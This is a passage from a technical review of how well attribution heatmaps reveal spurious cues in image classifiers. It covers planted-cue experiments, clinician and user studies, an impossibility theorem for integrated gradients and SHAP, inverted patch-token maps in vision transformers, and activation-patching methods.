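| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

As a rule of thumb, the researchers consider similarity of 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and anything above 0.75 high. The maps of the spurious networks highlight the tag, but so do the maps of the normal networks, which don't rely on it. For dog breeds the two are almost indistinguishable, and with plain gradients the normal network's maps are closer than the spurious network's to the ideal map for a network that relies only on the tag. The measure may partly explain this, since the ideal map is blank almost everywhere and any sparse map will resemble it.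 Still, a highlighted tag is weak evidence that a network relies on it. A false alarm of this kind may also explain why VGG-16's maps highlighted Anders and colleagues' garbage-truck watermark, which hardly affected accuracy.

Guided backpropagation has the highest scores in every column. It is the best method for confirming a cue that the network uses, but it is also the most likely to falsely indicate a cue that the network doesn't use.

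Adebayo and colleagues simulated the engineer's situation by comparing the maps of spurious and normal networks on images without the cue. If the maps look alike, they can't alert the engineer. On hand X-rays with the tag as the hidden cue, the similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation and between 0.35 and 0.39 for the other three methods. The researchers conclude that none of the methods reveals an unknown cue. That follows directly for guided backpropagation, but the other values are harder to interpret. A similarity of 0.35 means that the maps do differ, but two normal networks trained from different random starts might differ just as much. Without that comparison, the engineer can't tell whether the difference is a sign of a hidden cue.

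Blur defeated the attribution methods even when the researchers knew it was there. It has no outline for a map to pick out.

The paper also covers two explanation methods that don't produce heatmaps. In TCAV, a user supplies example pictures of a concept, such as hospital tags, and TCAV measures how sensitive a class score is to that concept's direction in the network's internal values. It detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur, and raised fewer false alarms. However, users can only test for a cue they have already thought of. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. In spurious networks, more of the top-ranked images contained the cue, provided the user started from a test image containing it.

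Heatmaps therefore have a narrow practical use. They can help confirm a suspicion that a classifier relies on a visible cue if the user computes them on images that contain the cue and for the class associated with it.

### Signs that a program can read and people can't

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object to grading maps by their similarity to an ideal map. They made artificial heatmaps for a task with a planted stripe, some perfect and some pure noise. The perfect maps scored 1.000 on SSIM and the noise scored 0.965, so SSIM hardly separates the two and can't be used to determine whether maps contain useful information.

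Their alternative replaces the human viewer with a classifier. For each cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They then trained the classifier on heatmaps from 70 networks of each kind to predict, from a single heatmap, which kind of network had produced it, and tested it on heatmaps from the remaining 60 networks. The classifier's test accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and a score of 50% is no better than guessing.

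The score has a basis in information theory. If the program is good enough, its average loss in bits approaches

loss ≈ 1 − D_JS( heatmaps of normal networks, heatmaps of spurious networks )

where D_JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two sets of heatmaps have the same distribution and 1 when they don't overlap at all. The programs were rarely good enough for this to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy.

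They used integrated gradients on two collections of simple computer-drawn shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, with a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image as the cue:

| Cue | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unrelated images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 71.7% | 61.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

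"Unrelated images" don't contain the cue and belong to classes that never had it in training. The program almost always recognised a spurious network on 3dshapes even from these images, although the researchers could see no obvious sign in the heatmaps. Learning a shortcut for one class evidently changes how a network processes images of other classes.

This result qualifies Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion but doesn't overturn it. The heatmaps do contain traces of an unknown cue, but people don't notice them. The cue was also unknown in a weaker sense here, because somebody had to know it to train the 70 spurious networks that the program learned from. An engineer with a single suspicious network has no such collection. A more realistic test would train the program on networks with several kinds of cue and then test it on networks with a kind it had never seen.

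*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) also compares a prediction with a reference group, for classifiers that receive an image together with a text. The method, CMA, assigns shares of each prediction to the image, the text and their interaction, and flags predictions whose shares are unusual. A planted marker in digit images raised the image's average share from 39.6% to 74.9%. CMA flagged every case in which the model followed an image shortcut and 73.8% of those in which it followed a text shortcut, with no false alarms. Each group had at most 15 inputs, so the true rate of false alarms could be well above zero.

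### When the missing cue is the evidence

A network that has learned "white corner means automobile" can also treat an ordinary corner as evidence against an automobile. In such a photograph, the cause of a mistake is something that isn't there. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a textbook written largely by an AI model, includes an exercise on this. A small network learns to tell cats from automobiles in CIFAR-10, with a white square of 5 × 5 pixels in the top left corner of every automobile in the training set. The table shows how often each map's brightest point fell inside that square, which covers 2.4% of the image:

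| Network trained | Test images | Accuracy | Gradient map peaks in the corner | Grad-CAM peaks in the corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the marker | With the marker | 83.5% | 0% | 0% |
| With the marker | With the marker | 98.0% | 96% | 100% |
| With the marker | Without the marker | 63.0% | 56% | 92% |

In the bottom row, where the images contain no marker, Grad-CAM still peaked at the marker's usual position 92% of the time. This can be a correct result, because a gradient measures how a small change to the image would affect the output, and brightening that corner may affect it more than any other edit. Occlusion would probably miss this sensitivity, because there is no marker to cover.

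Birchfield takes the 92% as a sign that Grad-CAM is the more trustworthy detector when the cue is out of sight, but the figure may instead come from blank maps. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero. If that leaves a map entirely blank, the standard Python functions for finding its largest value return the first position, which is the top left corner, where the marker was. Repeating the exercise with the marker in another corner would test this explanation.

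A similar experiment gave the opposite result for Grad-CAM. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, put a red square in the bottom right corner of training photographs of sheep and fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to tell sheep from cows. The network then often labelled sheep without the square as cows. On one of these misclassified photographs, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep. An engineer might conclude from this map that the network had based its prediction on the sheep but classified it wrongly.

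Bacha and George therefore make the heatmap on the training images instead. For each image, they compute how the loss would change with the network's weights, written ∇_θ L, and compare a training image with the test image:

S = cos( ∇_θ L(training image), ∇_θ L(test image) )

If S is high, a training step that lowers the loss on the training image also lowers it on the test image. The gradient of S with respect to the training image's pixels shows which part of that image most affects S. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images showed sheep with red squares, and the heatmaps highlighted the squares.

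Bacha and George tested the maps on 1,000 pairs of CIFAR-10 images, each made up of a training image and a test image. They masked all but a fifth of the training image's pixels, took one training step on it, and measured the change in loss on the test image. The loss fell by 0.078 on average when they kept the pixels ranked highest by the map, and rose by 0.083 when they kept a random fifth. The advantage was no longer statistically clear when they kept 70% of the pixels. The test covers a single small step, whereas a shortcut forms over thousands. The method also needs the training images, which an outside auditor may not have.

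In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) look for an unseen cue in a different way, by checking whether the model relies less on everything else. Their method is a form of occlusion that uses a named concept, such as "smiling", to choose the region to cover. It uses SigLIP to find 50 images that show the concept and the patches where it appears, then covers those patches and records the average fall in the class probability.

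In the planted-cue test, each class had a block of its own colour at a fixed position in 0% to 100% of the training images, in steps of 10%. A separate classifier was trained at each rate, and its reliance on the block was measured by the gap between its accuracy with and without blocks. A good method should give less credit to real concepts as this gap widens. The correlation was 0.85 for *Hide and Seek* on portraits and 0.82 on everyday scenes, compared with 0.27 and −0.42 for TCAV.

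The test doesn't show that the method can find the block, because Tokas and colleagues scored only the real concepts. A classifier that had become less confident on images without blocks could produce the same decline, since covering a face changes little if confidence is already low. But an auditor who finds that a network depends on none of the features it should use has reason to look for a shortcut, even without a particular one in mind.

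### Does training for a better map change the network?

If a map shows that a network relies on the wrong region, an obvious remedy is to train the network until the map looks right. This is explanation-guided learning. It adds a term to the loss:

total loss = classification loss + λ · guidance term

Dembinsky and colleagues tested whether adding a shortcut to the training images changes what a network relies on. They pasted items of clothing from Fashion-MNIST onto CIFAR-10 photographs and trained a ResNet-18 and a ViT to name the item. The shortcut was a coloured square in the top left corner, the type of background, or a tint over the whole picture. It matched the correct class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images.

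Two of the guidance terms act on the gradient map. "Invariance" penalises any attribution outside the object, and "Alignment" penalises a mismatch between the map and the object's outline. Two others act on the images. "Sufficiency" also trains the network to classify the object when everything around it is blank, and "Uncertainty" trains it to give an uncertain prediction when the object is covered.

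The map-based terms improved the maps, raising the share of attribution that fell on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but they raised accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer predicted the class by at most 1.6 points. Sufficiency improved the maps less but raised this accuracy by up to 4.8 points. The researchers chose λ separately for each term and each shortcut, using the same accuracy they report, so all these accuracy gains are somewhat optimistic.

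They also measured reliance directly, by showing the ResNet-18 only the object or only the shortcut:

preference for the object = accuracy on the object alone − accuracy on the shortcut alone

Sufficiency shifted this preference towards the object most reliably, mainly for the coloured square and for backgrounds strongly linked to the class. The effect was weaker for the tint, which also colours the object, so blanking the surroundings doesn't remove it.

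Results from other attribution methods are further evidence that guidance changed the gradient maps more than it changed the network. Training on gradient maps also improved the maps from SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which also use gradients. Maps from the removal methods (occlusion, LIME and SHAP) improved less, and less consistently. They should have improved about as much if the network had switched to using the object.

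Guidance seemed to succeed on almost every measure when the coloured square matched 95% of the time and all four guidance terms were combined. The ResNet-18 became more accurate without the shortcut, did better on objects alone and worse on squares alone, and had maps that concentrated on the object. But DDS fell across the explanation methods. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that guidance moved the maps further towards the object than it moved the network's behaviour. Before guidance, the maps had pointed at the square, which was accurate because the network used the square.

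If an engineer trains a classifier using its attribution map, the map may stop showing the local cue while the classifier still relies heavily on it. Changing the training images is a better remedy when the cue can be separated from the object.

### What people do with the maps

A faithful map is of little use if people misread it. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) tested whether heatmaps help people predict a classifier's behavior. Its 1,150 participants studied a classifier's labels and heatmaps, then predicted its labels for new images. The heatmaps helped with a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background and with one that sorted leaves. None of the attribution methods tested helped with ImageNet photographs.

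In *HIVE* (2022), Kim, Meister and colleagues tested four kinds of explanation, including Grad-CAM and BagNet, in studies with nearly 1,000 people. Explanations made participants trust predictions, even wrong ones, and participants had difficulty telling wrong predictions from right ones. BagNet's heatmaps are exact, so unfaithful maps can't explain the BagNet results.

Adebayo and colleagues ran their own study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, with or without an explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend it, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some of them learned in advance that the classifier might rely on a spurious cue. The table gives the median ratings:

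| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Spurious network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who were warned that there might be a cue to look for and also had TCAV rejected the spurious network. Without the warning, SmoothGrad heatmaps lowered the spurious network's median rating from 4 to 3 and left the normal network's at 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital given that rating might well install the system. The warning changed neither median for participants who saw heatmaps.

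*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether image-based explanations help clinicians notice a biased model. The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, 226 saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. They read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

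Diagnostic accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher with an ordinary model and its explanations than without AI. This gain includes the effect of the prediction, so it cannot all be attributed to the heatmap. When the model was systematically biased, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and the explanations did not make up for the loss. The participants worked from written cases in a survey, whereas clinicians who used one model every day might learn to recognise its faults or might stop looking at the heatmaps.

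Newer experiments with doctors have mostly used explanations of patient data instead of images, but two of their designs would suit heatmaps. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, every intensive-care doctor saw some cases with AI advice alone and others with advice plus an explanation, which separates the effect of the advice from that of the explanation for each doctor. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, clinicians handled ten cases with explanations that the researchers had scrambled without telling them. A heatmap trial could similarly show some doctors the map of a different patient's X-ray. If they trusted the model just as much as doctors who saw the correct map, the content of the map would have played no part in their trust.

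## What theory says attribution maps cannot settle

Some failures in these tests come from inaccurate maps, and others from people misreading them. But even a perfectly computed map may not be enough to answer a simple question about the network. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove that for some questions, a person who sees only the scores from integrated gradients or SHAP can do no better than guessing.

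### Three networks with the same score

Suppose a network's "garbage truck" logit depends only on the opacity x of a logo, from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid). The photograph has x = 0.5, and the baseline is the same photograph without the logo. The table gives three networks that could have produced the score. Each logit is linear between the listed points.

| Network | Logit at x = 0 | At 0.4 | At 0.5 | At 0.6 | Score for the logo |
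|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Flat | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Falling | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

With only one feature, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give it the whole difference, f(0.5) − f(0) = 2. An auditor might ask whether making the logo slightly more solid would raise the logit. This change would raise it in the rising network, leave it unchanged in the flat one, and lower it in the falling one.

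The sign of the score doesn't help either. If the falling network had a logit of 7 at x = 0, the logo's score would be −5, even though the network's output between 0.4 and 0.6 would be the same.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. Let f be the logit, φ_j the score of feature *j*, and μ the distribution of baseline images. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the image's logit and the average baseline logit:

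φ_1 + … + φ_d = f(x) − E_μ[f(X)]

Linearity, in the sense that the proof needs, concerns networks that are sums of one-feature functions, f(x) = f_1(x_1) + … + f_d(x_d). For these, each feature must get the score that its own function would get alone. The two properties together leave only one possible score:

φ_j = f_j(x_j) − E_μ[f_j(X_j)]

A weaker kind of linearity, in which adding two networks adds their scores, would not be enough. With two features, a method could give feature 1 the slope of the logit and feature 2 the rest of the total. This method is complete and its scores add, yet it reveals exactly how the logit responds to a tiny change in feature 1.

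The user's task is to choose between two hypotheses about the network near the image x, for example that the logit rises with feature *j* or that it falls. A decision rule takes the scores and returns an answer, and it may toss a coin. Its sensitivity is its lowest probability of a correct answer over all the falling networks in the class, and its specificity is the same for the rising ones. The theorem states that

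sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Somebody who ignores the scores and answers "falls" with probability *p* already reaches p + (1 − p) = 1.

Bilodeau and colleagues require only a "moderately rich" class of models. The class must include models that behave in either way near x and take suitable values further away, and some baseline images must lie outside the neighbourhood of x. Neural networks easily meet this requirement, but linear models don't, because a linear model's slope near x also fixes its value at the baseline.

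The proof generalises the table:

1. Pick one function of feature *j* that rises near x and another that falls.
2. Raise or lower each function far from x, where the baseline images are, until both give feature *j* the same score. This leaves their behaviour near x unchanged.
3. Add the same functions of the other features to both, so that all the other scores match too.
4. The decision rule now receives identical scores for the two networks, so it answers "falls" with the same probability *p* for each. It is right about the falling network with probability *p* and about the rising one with probability 1 − p.

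The worst case over the whole class is at least as bad as this pair, which gives the bound. Unlike the either-or classifier and similar models, these networks have no interactions between features, so the ambiguity doesn't depend on cues interacting.

### How far the theorem reaches

This is a worst-case result. It proves that misleading pairs of networks exist, but it does not show whether ordinary training produces them or how often a user would encounter one. It also assumes the user knows nothing about the network except its scores.

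The choice of question matters just as much. If the auditor had asked how far the logit would fall without the logo, the score of 2 would have been correct for all three networks. But the same score can mislead someone who uses it to predict the effect of a small change. Bilodeau and colleagues apply their result to such local behaviour, to the search for spurious features, and to recourse (advising people how to change a decision that went against them).

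The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, which is not complete. At x = 0.5 the gradient is 10 in the rising network, 0 in the flat one and −10 in the falling one, so the auditor can use it to answer the question for a small enough change. But a logit that rises at 0.5 could start falling at 0.51, and the gradient at 0.5 would not show this.

Occlusion isn't complete in general either, but it fails on the same pairs of networks. On a sum of one-feature functions, covering feature *j* changes the logit by f_j(x_j) minus the baseline value of f_j, which is the formula the proof uses.

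Bilodeau and colleagues show that once the user has defined the question concretely, repeatedly evaluating the model can outperform many complex attribution methods. For the logo, running the network at x = 0.6 is enough to tell the three cases apart.

Harder questions, such as whether any permitted change to a region would flip the label, need more runs. If a share *q* of the permitted changes flips the label, *n* random trials all miss those changes with probability (1 − q)^n. For q = 5%, 59 trials bring this probability below 5%. If only one change in a million flips the label, random trials will probably miss it, and ruling out such a change requires some assumption about how abruptly the logit can vary.

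### What the theorem is not

The theorem is about what follows when a method has both completeness and linearity, as integrated gradients and SHAP do. Some later papers misreport it as a conflict between the two properties. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) states that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

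Caraker and colleagues prove a different limit that concerns retraining. When two features are strongly correlated, training from different random starts can produce equally good models that rank the two in opposite orders. A ranking that stays the same after retraining can't match both models unless it ties the two features. Averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 models reduced ranking reversals to below 1%, but the average describes the group of models, not the one a hospital has installed. The experiments mainly use tabular data. For images, the result implies that an accurate map of one network may not hold for another trained on the same photographs.

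A patch's score can also correctly reflect the network's reliance on that patch, yet mislead readers about whether the patch itself carries information about the label. Suppose the label y is 1 or −1, an object patch has brightness x_1 = y + n, and a background patch has brightness x_2 = n, where n is the random lighting. A network that computes f = x_1 − x_2 recovers the label exactly. If y = 1 and n = 3, then with a black baseline the object patch scores 4 and the background patch scores −3. The network needs the background patch to cancel the lighting, even though that patch alone reveals nothing about the label.

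Statisticians call x_2 a suppressor variable. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, many popular methods, including Shapley values, LIME, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, give suppressors non-zero scores. So a background patch can be bright in an attribution map without being a shortcut in the sense of a pattern associated with the class.

### Reading class scores from patch tokens

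The methods in the theorem work from the network's inputs and outputs. With a vision transformer, a researcher can produce a map with less compute by applying the classification head, which normally reads only the class token, to every patch token. Each patch's score is its logit for the image's true class. For CLIP, the score is the similarity between the projected patch token and the text "a photo of a" followed by the class name.

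The idea comes from the logit lens, a technique for reading the intermediate states of language models. Many researchers expect an elephant's patches to score higher for "elephant" than the grass around it. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, tested this expectation on dozens of pretrained networks, using ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. For each image they averaged the scores of the patch tokens on the object (S_obj) and of those on the background (S_bg), and then computed

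A = share of images in which S_obj > S_bg

They call a network aligned if A is at least two thirds, inverted if A is below one third, and "unexplainable" in between. They usually decoded the second-to-last layer, because in most of these networks training does not directly constrain the patch tokens in the last layer.

Of the 25 classifiers, 19 were aligned, two were unexplainable and four were inverted. These five show the spread:

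| Classifier | A | Accuracy on the same images |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 98.4% | 91.2% |
| DeiT-B/16 | 92.2% | 95.6% |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 63.5% | 92.6% |
| ViT-B/16, trained with SAM | 6.4% | 92.4% |
| DeiT-S/16 | 1.4% | 90.6% |

A network's accuracy does not indicate which direction its attribution maps point. DeiT-B and DeiT-S, a larger and a smaller network from the same family, have maps that point in opposite directions. In a standard ViT, inverted maps were associated with SAM, a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

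All 41 image-text models were inverted. CLIP-B/16 had an A of 2.0%. The highest A was 22.5%, for a SigLIP model that Schaffer and colleagues trained themselves. It had the same image encoder as one of the CLIP models but a different loss function, so CLIP's particular loss is not the only cause of the inversion.

The measure A counts only whether the object or the background scores higher, so a tiny difference in every image could produce an extreme value. In DeiT-S the difference was larger, with an average logit of −4.73 on the object and −0.57 on the background. The inversion also remained when Schaffer and colleagues corrected for the lengths of the vectors. A middling value of A can hide differences between kinds of object. In the last layer of DINOv2-L/14, maps for objects other than animals were aligned, while those for animals were not clearly aligned or inverted.

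A high value of A doesn't make a map faithful either, because if a classifier relies on a watermark in the corner, a faithful map should favour the corner.

To find out what determines the direction, the researchers trained several hundred small transformers on artificial images, each with a patch of patterned noise hidden in a noisy background. Classifiers tended towards aligned maps when the background noise was much stronger than the patch's, and towards inverted maps when it was much weaker. The random start of training also mattered. In one image-text set-up, three runs that differed only in their random start produced an aligned, an inverted and an unexplainable network.

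### One optimal rule, opposite maps

An inverted map need not be a symptom of a hidden flaw in the network. Schaffer and colleagues show this by constructing a tiny transformer that classifies as well as possible and can have any of the three kinds of map.

Its "image" is a row of N numbers. One position, chosen at random, holds an object whose value depends on the class, and all the others hold noise that is unrelated to the class. For a given class, let E_n be the evidence at position *n*, which is proportional to how much likelier the value there would be if it came from an object of this class and not from the background. Since the object could be anywhere, the best possible classifier adds up the evidence from all positions:

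logit = log(E_1 + … + E_N) + β

The constant β reflects how common the class is and how widely its values vary. Write V for the sum of the evidence. The transformer computes the logit in three steps:

1. Each patch token starts with its own evidence E_n, and the class token starts with 0.
2. Attention weights all tokens equally and adds α · V to each of them, where α is a number set by the weights. The class token now holds α · V, and patch token *n* holds E_n + α · V.
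3. The classification head divides by α, takes the logarithm and adds β.

For the class token, α cancels and the result is log(V) + β, the optimal logit. For a patch token, the same head gives

score_n = log(V + E_n/α) + β

Patches with more evidence get higher scores if α is positive and lower scores if α is −1 or lower. (Between −1 and 0, the sum inside the logarithm could be negative.) If α is very large in magnitude, the last term almost vanishes and all patches score nearly the same.

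Take one object patch with evidence 6 and two background patches with evidence 1 each, so that V = 8, and let β = 0:

| α | Class-token logit | Object patch | Each background patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.08 | 2.64 | 2.20 |
| −1 | 2.08 | 0.69 | 1.95 |
| 100 | 2.08 | 2.09 | 2.08 |

The three networks return the same logits for every possible image, so they all have the same training loss. In a single image, a background value may by chance resemble the object more than the object itself does, so the theorem states the direction of the map as an average over images. This direction holds for every class whose values are distributed differently from the background's.

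The toy model differs from real networks in several ways. Its head includes a logarithm, whereas real heads are usually linear. Dropping the logarithm doesn't change the predicted class or the direction of the map, but it makes the probabilities inexact. The model also needs more dimensions per token than there are classes, which many real ViTs don't have, and it decodes patch tokens that the loss doesn't use. As a check on this last difference, the researchers also decoded the last layer of the real networks, and every network stayed in the same category. The toy model can't explain why DeiT-S came out inverted and DeiT-B did not.

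### Behaviour and internal maps

Bilodeau and colleagues show that networks that behave differently can have the same attribution scores, so a map computed from inputs and outputs may not identify how the network behaves. Schaffer and colleagues show the reverse for maps read from internal values, which may change even when the network's behaviour stays the same on every possible image.

Neither result implies the other. Integrated gradients, Shapley values and occlusion would produce the same map for every α in the toy transformer, because they depend only on the function it computes. *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* describes this property, implementation invariance, as giving identical attributions to any two networks with equal outputs on all inputs. Decoded patch maps don't have it. But the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues can still apply to methods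 that do, such as integrated gradients.

In the toy transformer with α = −1, the background contains no information about the class, and evidence from every position contributes to the logit in the same way. An auditor who sees a decoded map with a dark elephant on bright grass may wrongly conclude that the network recognises elephants by the grass. Editing the elephant and the grass separately would reveal the mistake.

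The decoded map still accurately reflects that the patch tokens of the three toy networks hold different numbers. A researcher explaining how a network computes its answer has to describe those numbers, but they don't show which patches the answer depends on.

### Assumptions and designs that restore a guarantee

Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution depends on choices such as the baseline, and that researchers should report these choices along with the heatmap. Reporting them doesn't make the map correct, but an auditor who knows more about the network can conclude more from the map. If the auditor knew that the logit never changes direction as the logo becomes more solid, the score of 2 would rule out the falling network, though not the flat one. If the logit changed linearly from the baseline to the image, the score would determine the slope.

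Direct testing is reliable when there is a limit on how steeply the logit can change. Suppose the logit changes by at most 20 for each unit of opacity. Running the network at 11 evenly spaced values from 0.4 to 0.6 then gives the logit to within 0.2 everywhere in that range, because no value is more than 0.01 from a tested one. But the number of runs grows quickly with the number of features. Testing every combination of those 11 values for ten features takes 11¹⁰ runs, or about 26 billion.

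Another option is to restrict the network, as BagNet does. You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, treat BagNet as one of a family of networks whose output is a weighted sum over groups of features:

f(x) = Σ_i θ_i(x) · h(x restricted to group G_i)

They prove that groups of a single feature are too small for some simple functions. The two-patch network that needs both cues shows why. Let *a* and *b* be the scores of the two patches. They should predict a logit of 0 when only one patch is visible and 4 when both are, so the total error is

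|a| + |b| + |4 − a − b|

This error is at least 4 for any choice of scores. A single group containing both patches, with a score of 4, has no error. The either-or network needs three groups, with scores of 4 for each patch alone and −4 for the pair. More generally, You et al. prove that a polynomial with *m* terms needs at most *m* groups.

One attribution system learns to choose sets that each contain a fifth of the image's patches. It runs an ordinary pretrained network on each set with the rest of the image masked, then adds up the results using learned weights. The terms sum exactly to the system's output for that image. But the system looks at the whole image to choose both the sets and the weights, so covering one patch could change every term. BagNet avoids this problem because its patches are fixed and equally weighted.

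Making the logit the average of the decoded patch tokens' scores lets training act on those scores directly, but it doesn't guarantee a correct map if the tokens can exchange information first. A transformer layer could replace every score *s* with 2*m* − *s*, where *m* is the average score. This reverses the map but leaves the average, and therefore the logit, unchanged. Scores of 6, 1 and 1, for example, become about −0.7, 4.3 and 4.3. The guarantee also requires each score to depend only on its own patch, and a vision transformer with attention doesn't meet that condition.

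## Interventions inside the network

Editing an image shows whether a cue affects the predicted label. Researchers read or replace the network's intermediate activations to find out how the cue's influence gets from its patch to the logits. In a vision transformer, these activations soon combine information from several patches, because attention mixes information between the patch tokens.

### How patch tokens mix

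Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, measured one effect of this mixing. They scored each patch by how closely its final token resembles the class token:

S_i = (h_i · h_class) / (‖h_i‖ ‖h_class‖)

In a ViT trained on ImageNet labels, most of the high scores went to background patches. The top-scoring patch lay inside the box around the object in only 42.7% of images, compared with 68.4% for a ResNet, where the average over all positions replaced the class token.

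The researchers then masked patches in the input images and ran the ViT again. Masking up to 70% of the patches, starting with the highest scores, did not reduce accuracy and sometimes raised it slightly. Masking the lowest-scoring patches first cut accuracy by up to 60%. The pixels under the high-scoring tokens were therefore mostly dispensable. Those tokens probably resembled the class token because they had picked up information about the object from elsewhere in the image. (The toy transformer described earlier shows that even an optimal classifier can have such a map.)

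Shi and colleagues call this behaviour "lazy aggregation" and describe the background patches as shortcuts. But a shortcut in the usual sense would fail when the background changed, and this ViT kept its accuracy with much of the background removed.

Long-range attention seems to be partly responsible for the mixing. Restricting attention to small windows in every layer of a smaller ViT raised the share of images whose top-scoring patch fell on the object from 50.1% to 59.8%. Accuracy dropped from 72.3% to 63.9%, so the network also needs long-range attention to classify well.

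To test whether the network uses the information that its background tokens have picked up, an experimenter has to change the tokens and leave the image unchanged. Masking pixels can't show whether the network uses that information.

### Activation patching step by step

Activation patching copies internal values from one run of a network into another. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, give a simple example using a ViT that they trained to count black shapes on an empty background. One image shows a square and a rectangle, and a second shows only the square. The network correctly answers 2 and 1. To test a token at a given layer, they proceed as follows:

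1. Run the network on the two-shape image and save the values of all tokens.
2. Run it on the one-shape image up to the chosen layer.
3. Replace the token's value there with the saved one.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual, and compare the logits for "2" and "1".

If the answer changes from 1 to 2, the copied value influenced it. Which tokens had this effect depended on the layer:

| Values copied into the one-shape run | Layers where the answer changes to 2 |
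|---|---|
| Tokens at the rectangle's position | Early |
| Token at the square's position | Middle |
| Class token | Last |

The first row is unsurprising because early tokens still describe their own patches. In the second row, the copied token belongs to a square that looks the same in both images. By the middle layers, this token contains enough information about the rectangle to change the count. Huang and Chang found the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images.

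However, the middle-layer tokens do not hold an exact count. When the researchers copied the rectangle's token from a three-shape image into an image showing only the rectangle, the answer rose to 2 in some middle layers but never to 3.

### Patching as an attribution method

Izadi and colleagues turned activation patching into an attribution method called CAAP (Causal Attribution via Activation Patching). CAAP runs the network on the photograph and on a blank white image and saves the values from both. For each patch *i*, it then builds a mixed run in which the tokens at that patch and its immediate neighbours come from the photograph and all other patch tokens come from the blank image. The class token reads this mixture, and the patch's score is the resulting class score:

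A_i = f_c(tokens around patch *i* from the photograph, all others from the blank image)

CAAP copies the photograph's values through the first two thirds of the layers. After that, the copied tokens continue through the network as usual. The program gives each patch its own class token, so it can compute the scores for all patches in one additional run.

Unlike a method that inserts a patch's pixels into a blank image, CAAP copies the patch's tokens after they have interacted with the rest of the photograph. Izadi and colleagues tested it on ImageNet with four large ViTs. The first two columns of numbers give the average class score during insertion minus the average during deletion, in percentage points. The last two show how often the map's brightest point fell on the object:

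| Network | Insertion minus deletion, CAAP | Same, best other method | Brightest point on object, CAAP | Same, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 30.8 | 22.8 | 73.4% | 53.1% |
| CLIP-L/14 | 41.5 | 31.0 | 74.2% | 56.3% |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 37.0 | 28.5 | 41.4% | 45.3% |
| DeiT3-L/16 | 33.3 | 35.8 | 82.8% | 70.3% |

CAAP did best in six of the eight comparisons. The insertion and deletion tests change pixels, so they provide some independent support for a method that changes internal values. The brightest-point test measures agreement with the object's position, not faithfulness.

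CAAP can also credit a patch with information from elsewhere in the image. In a network that needs both the logo and the loading hopper, for example, the logo's token may already contain information about the hopper by the middle layers. Copying that token could then produce a high garbage-truck score, which would correctly measure the token's effect but overstate what the logo contributes by itself.

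Faithfulness scores peaked when copying stopped at intermediate depths, which supports limiting it to two thirds of the layers. Izadi and colleagues acknowledge that CAAP measures each patch's effect separately and does not fully model interactions among patches.

### When a cue can no longer be withdrawn

*Inference Dynamics* (November 2026) uses patching to test how long a cue's effect can still be removed at the place where the cue entered the network. Its main experiments use two datasets of composite pictures. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds, and most of the training birds appear on the matching background, land or water. UrbanCars contains two misleading cues, the scene behind the car and a second object that appears with the car. This second object is closer to a local cue such as a logo than the Waterbirds background is.

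Because the pictures are composites, the experimenters can remove or replace the cue and keep the bird or car unchanged. They run the network on both versions. Let h_u⁺ be the value at position *u* in some layer for the original picture, and h_u⁻ the value for the version without the cue. The first measurement is locality, the share of the total difference that remains at the cue's original position:

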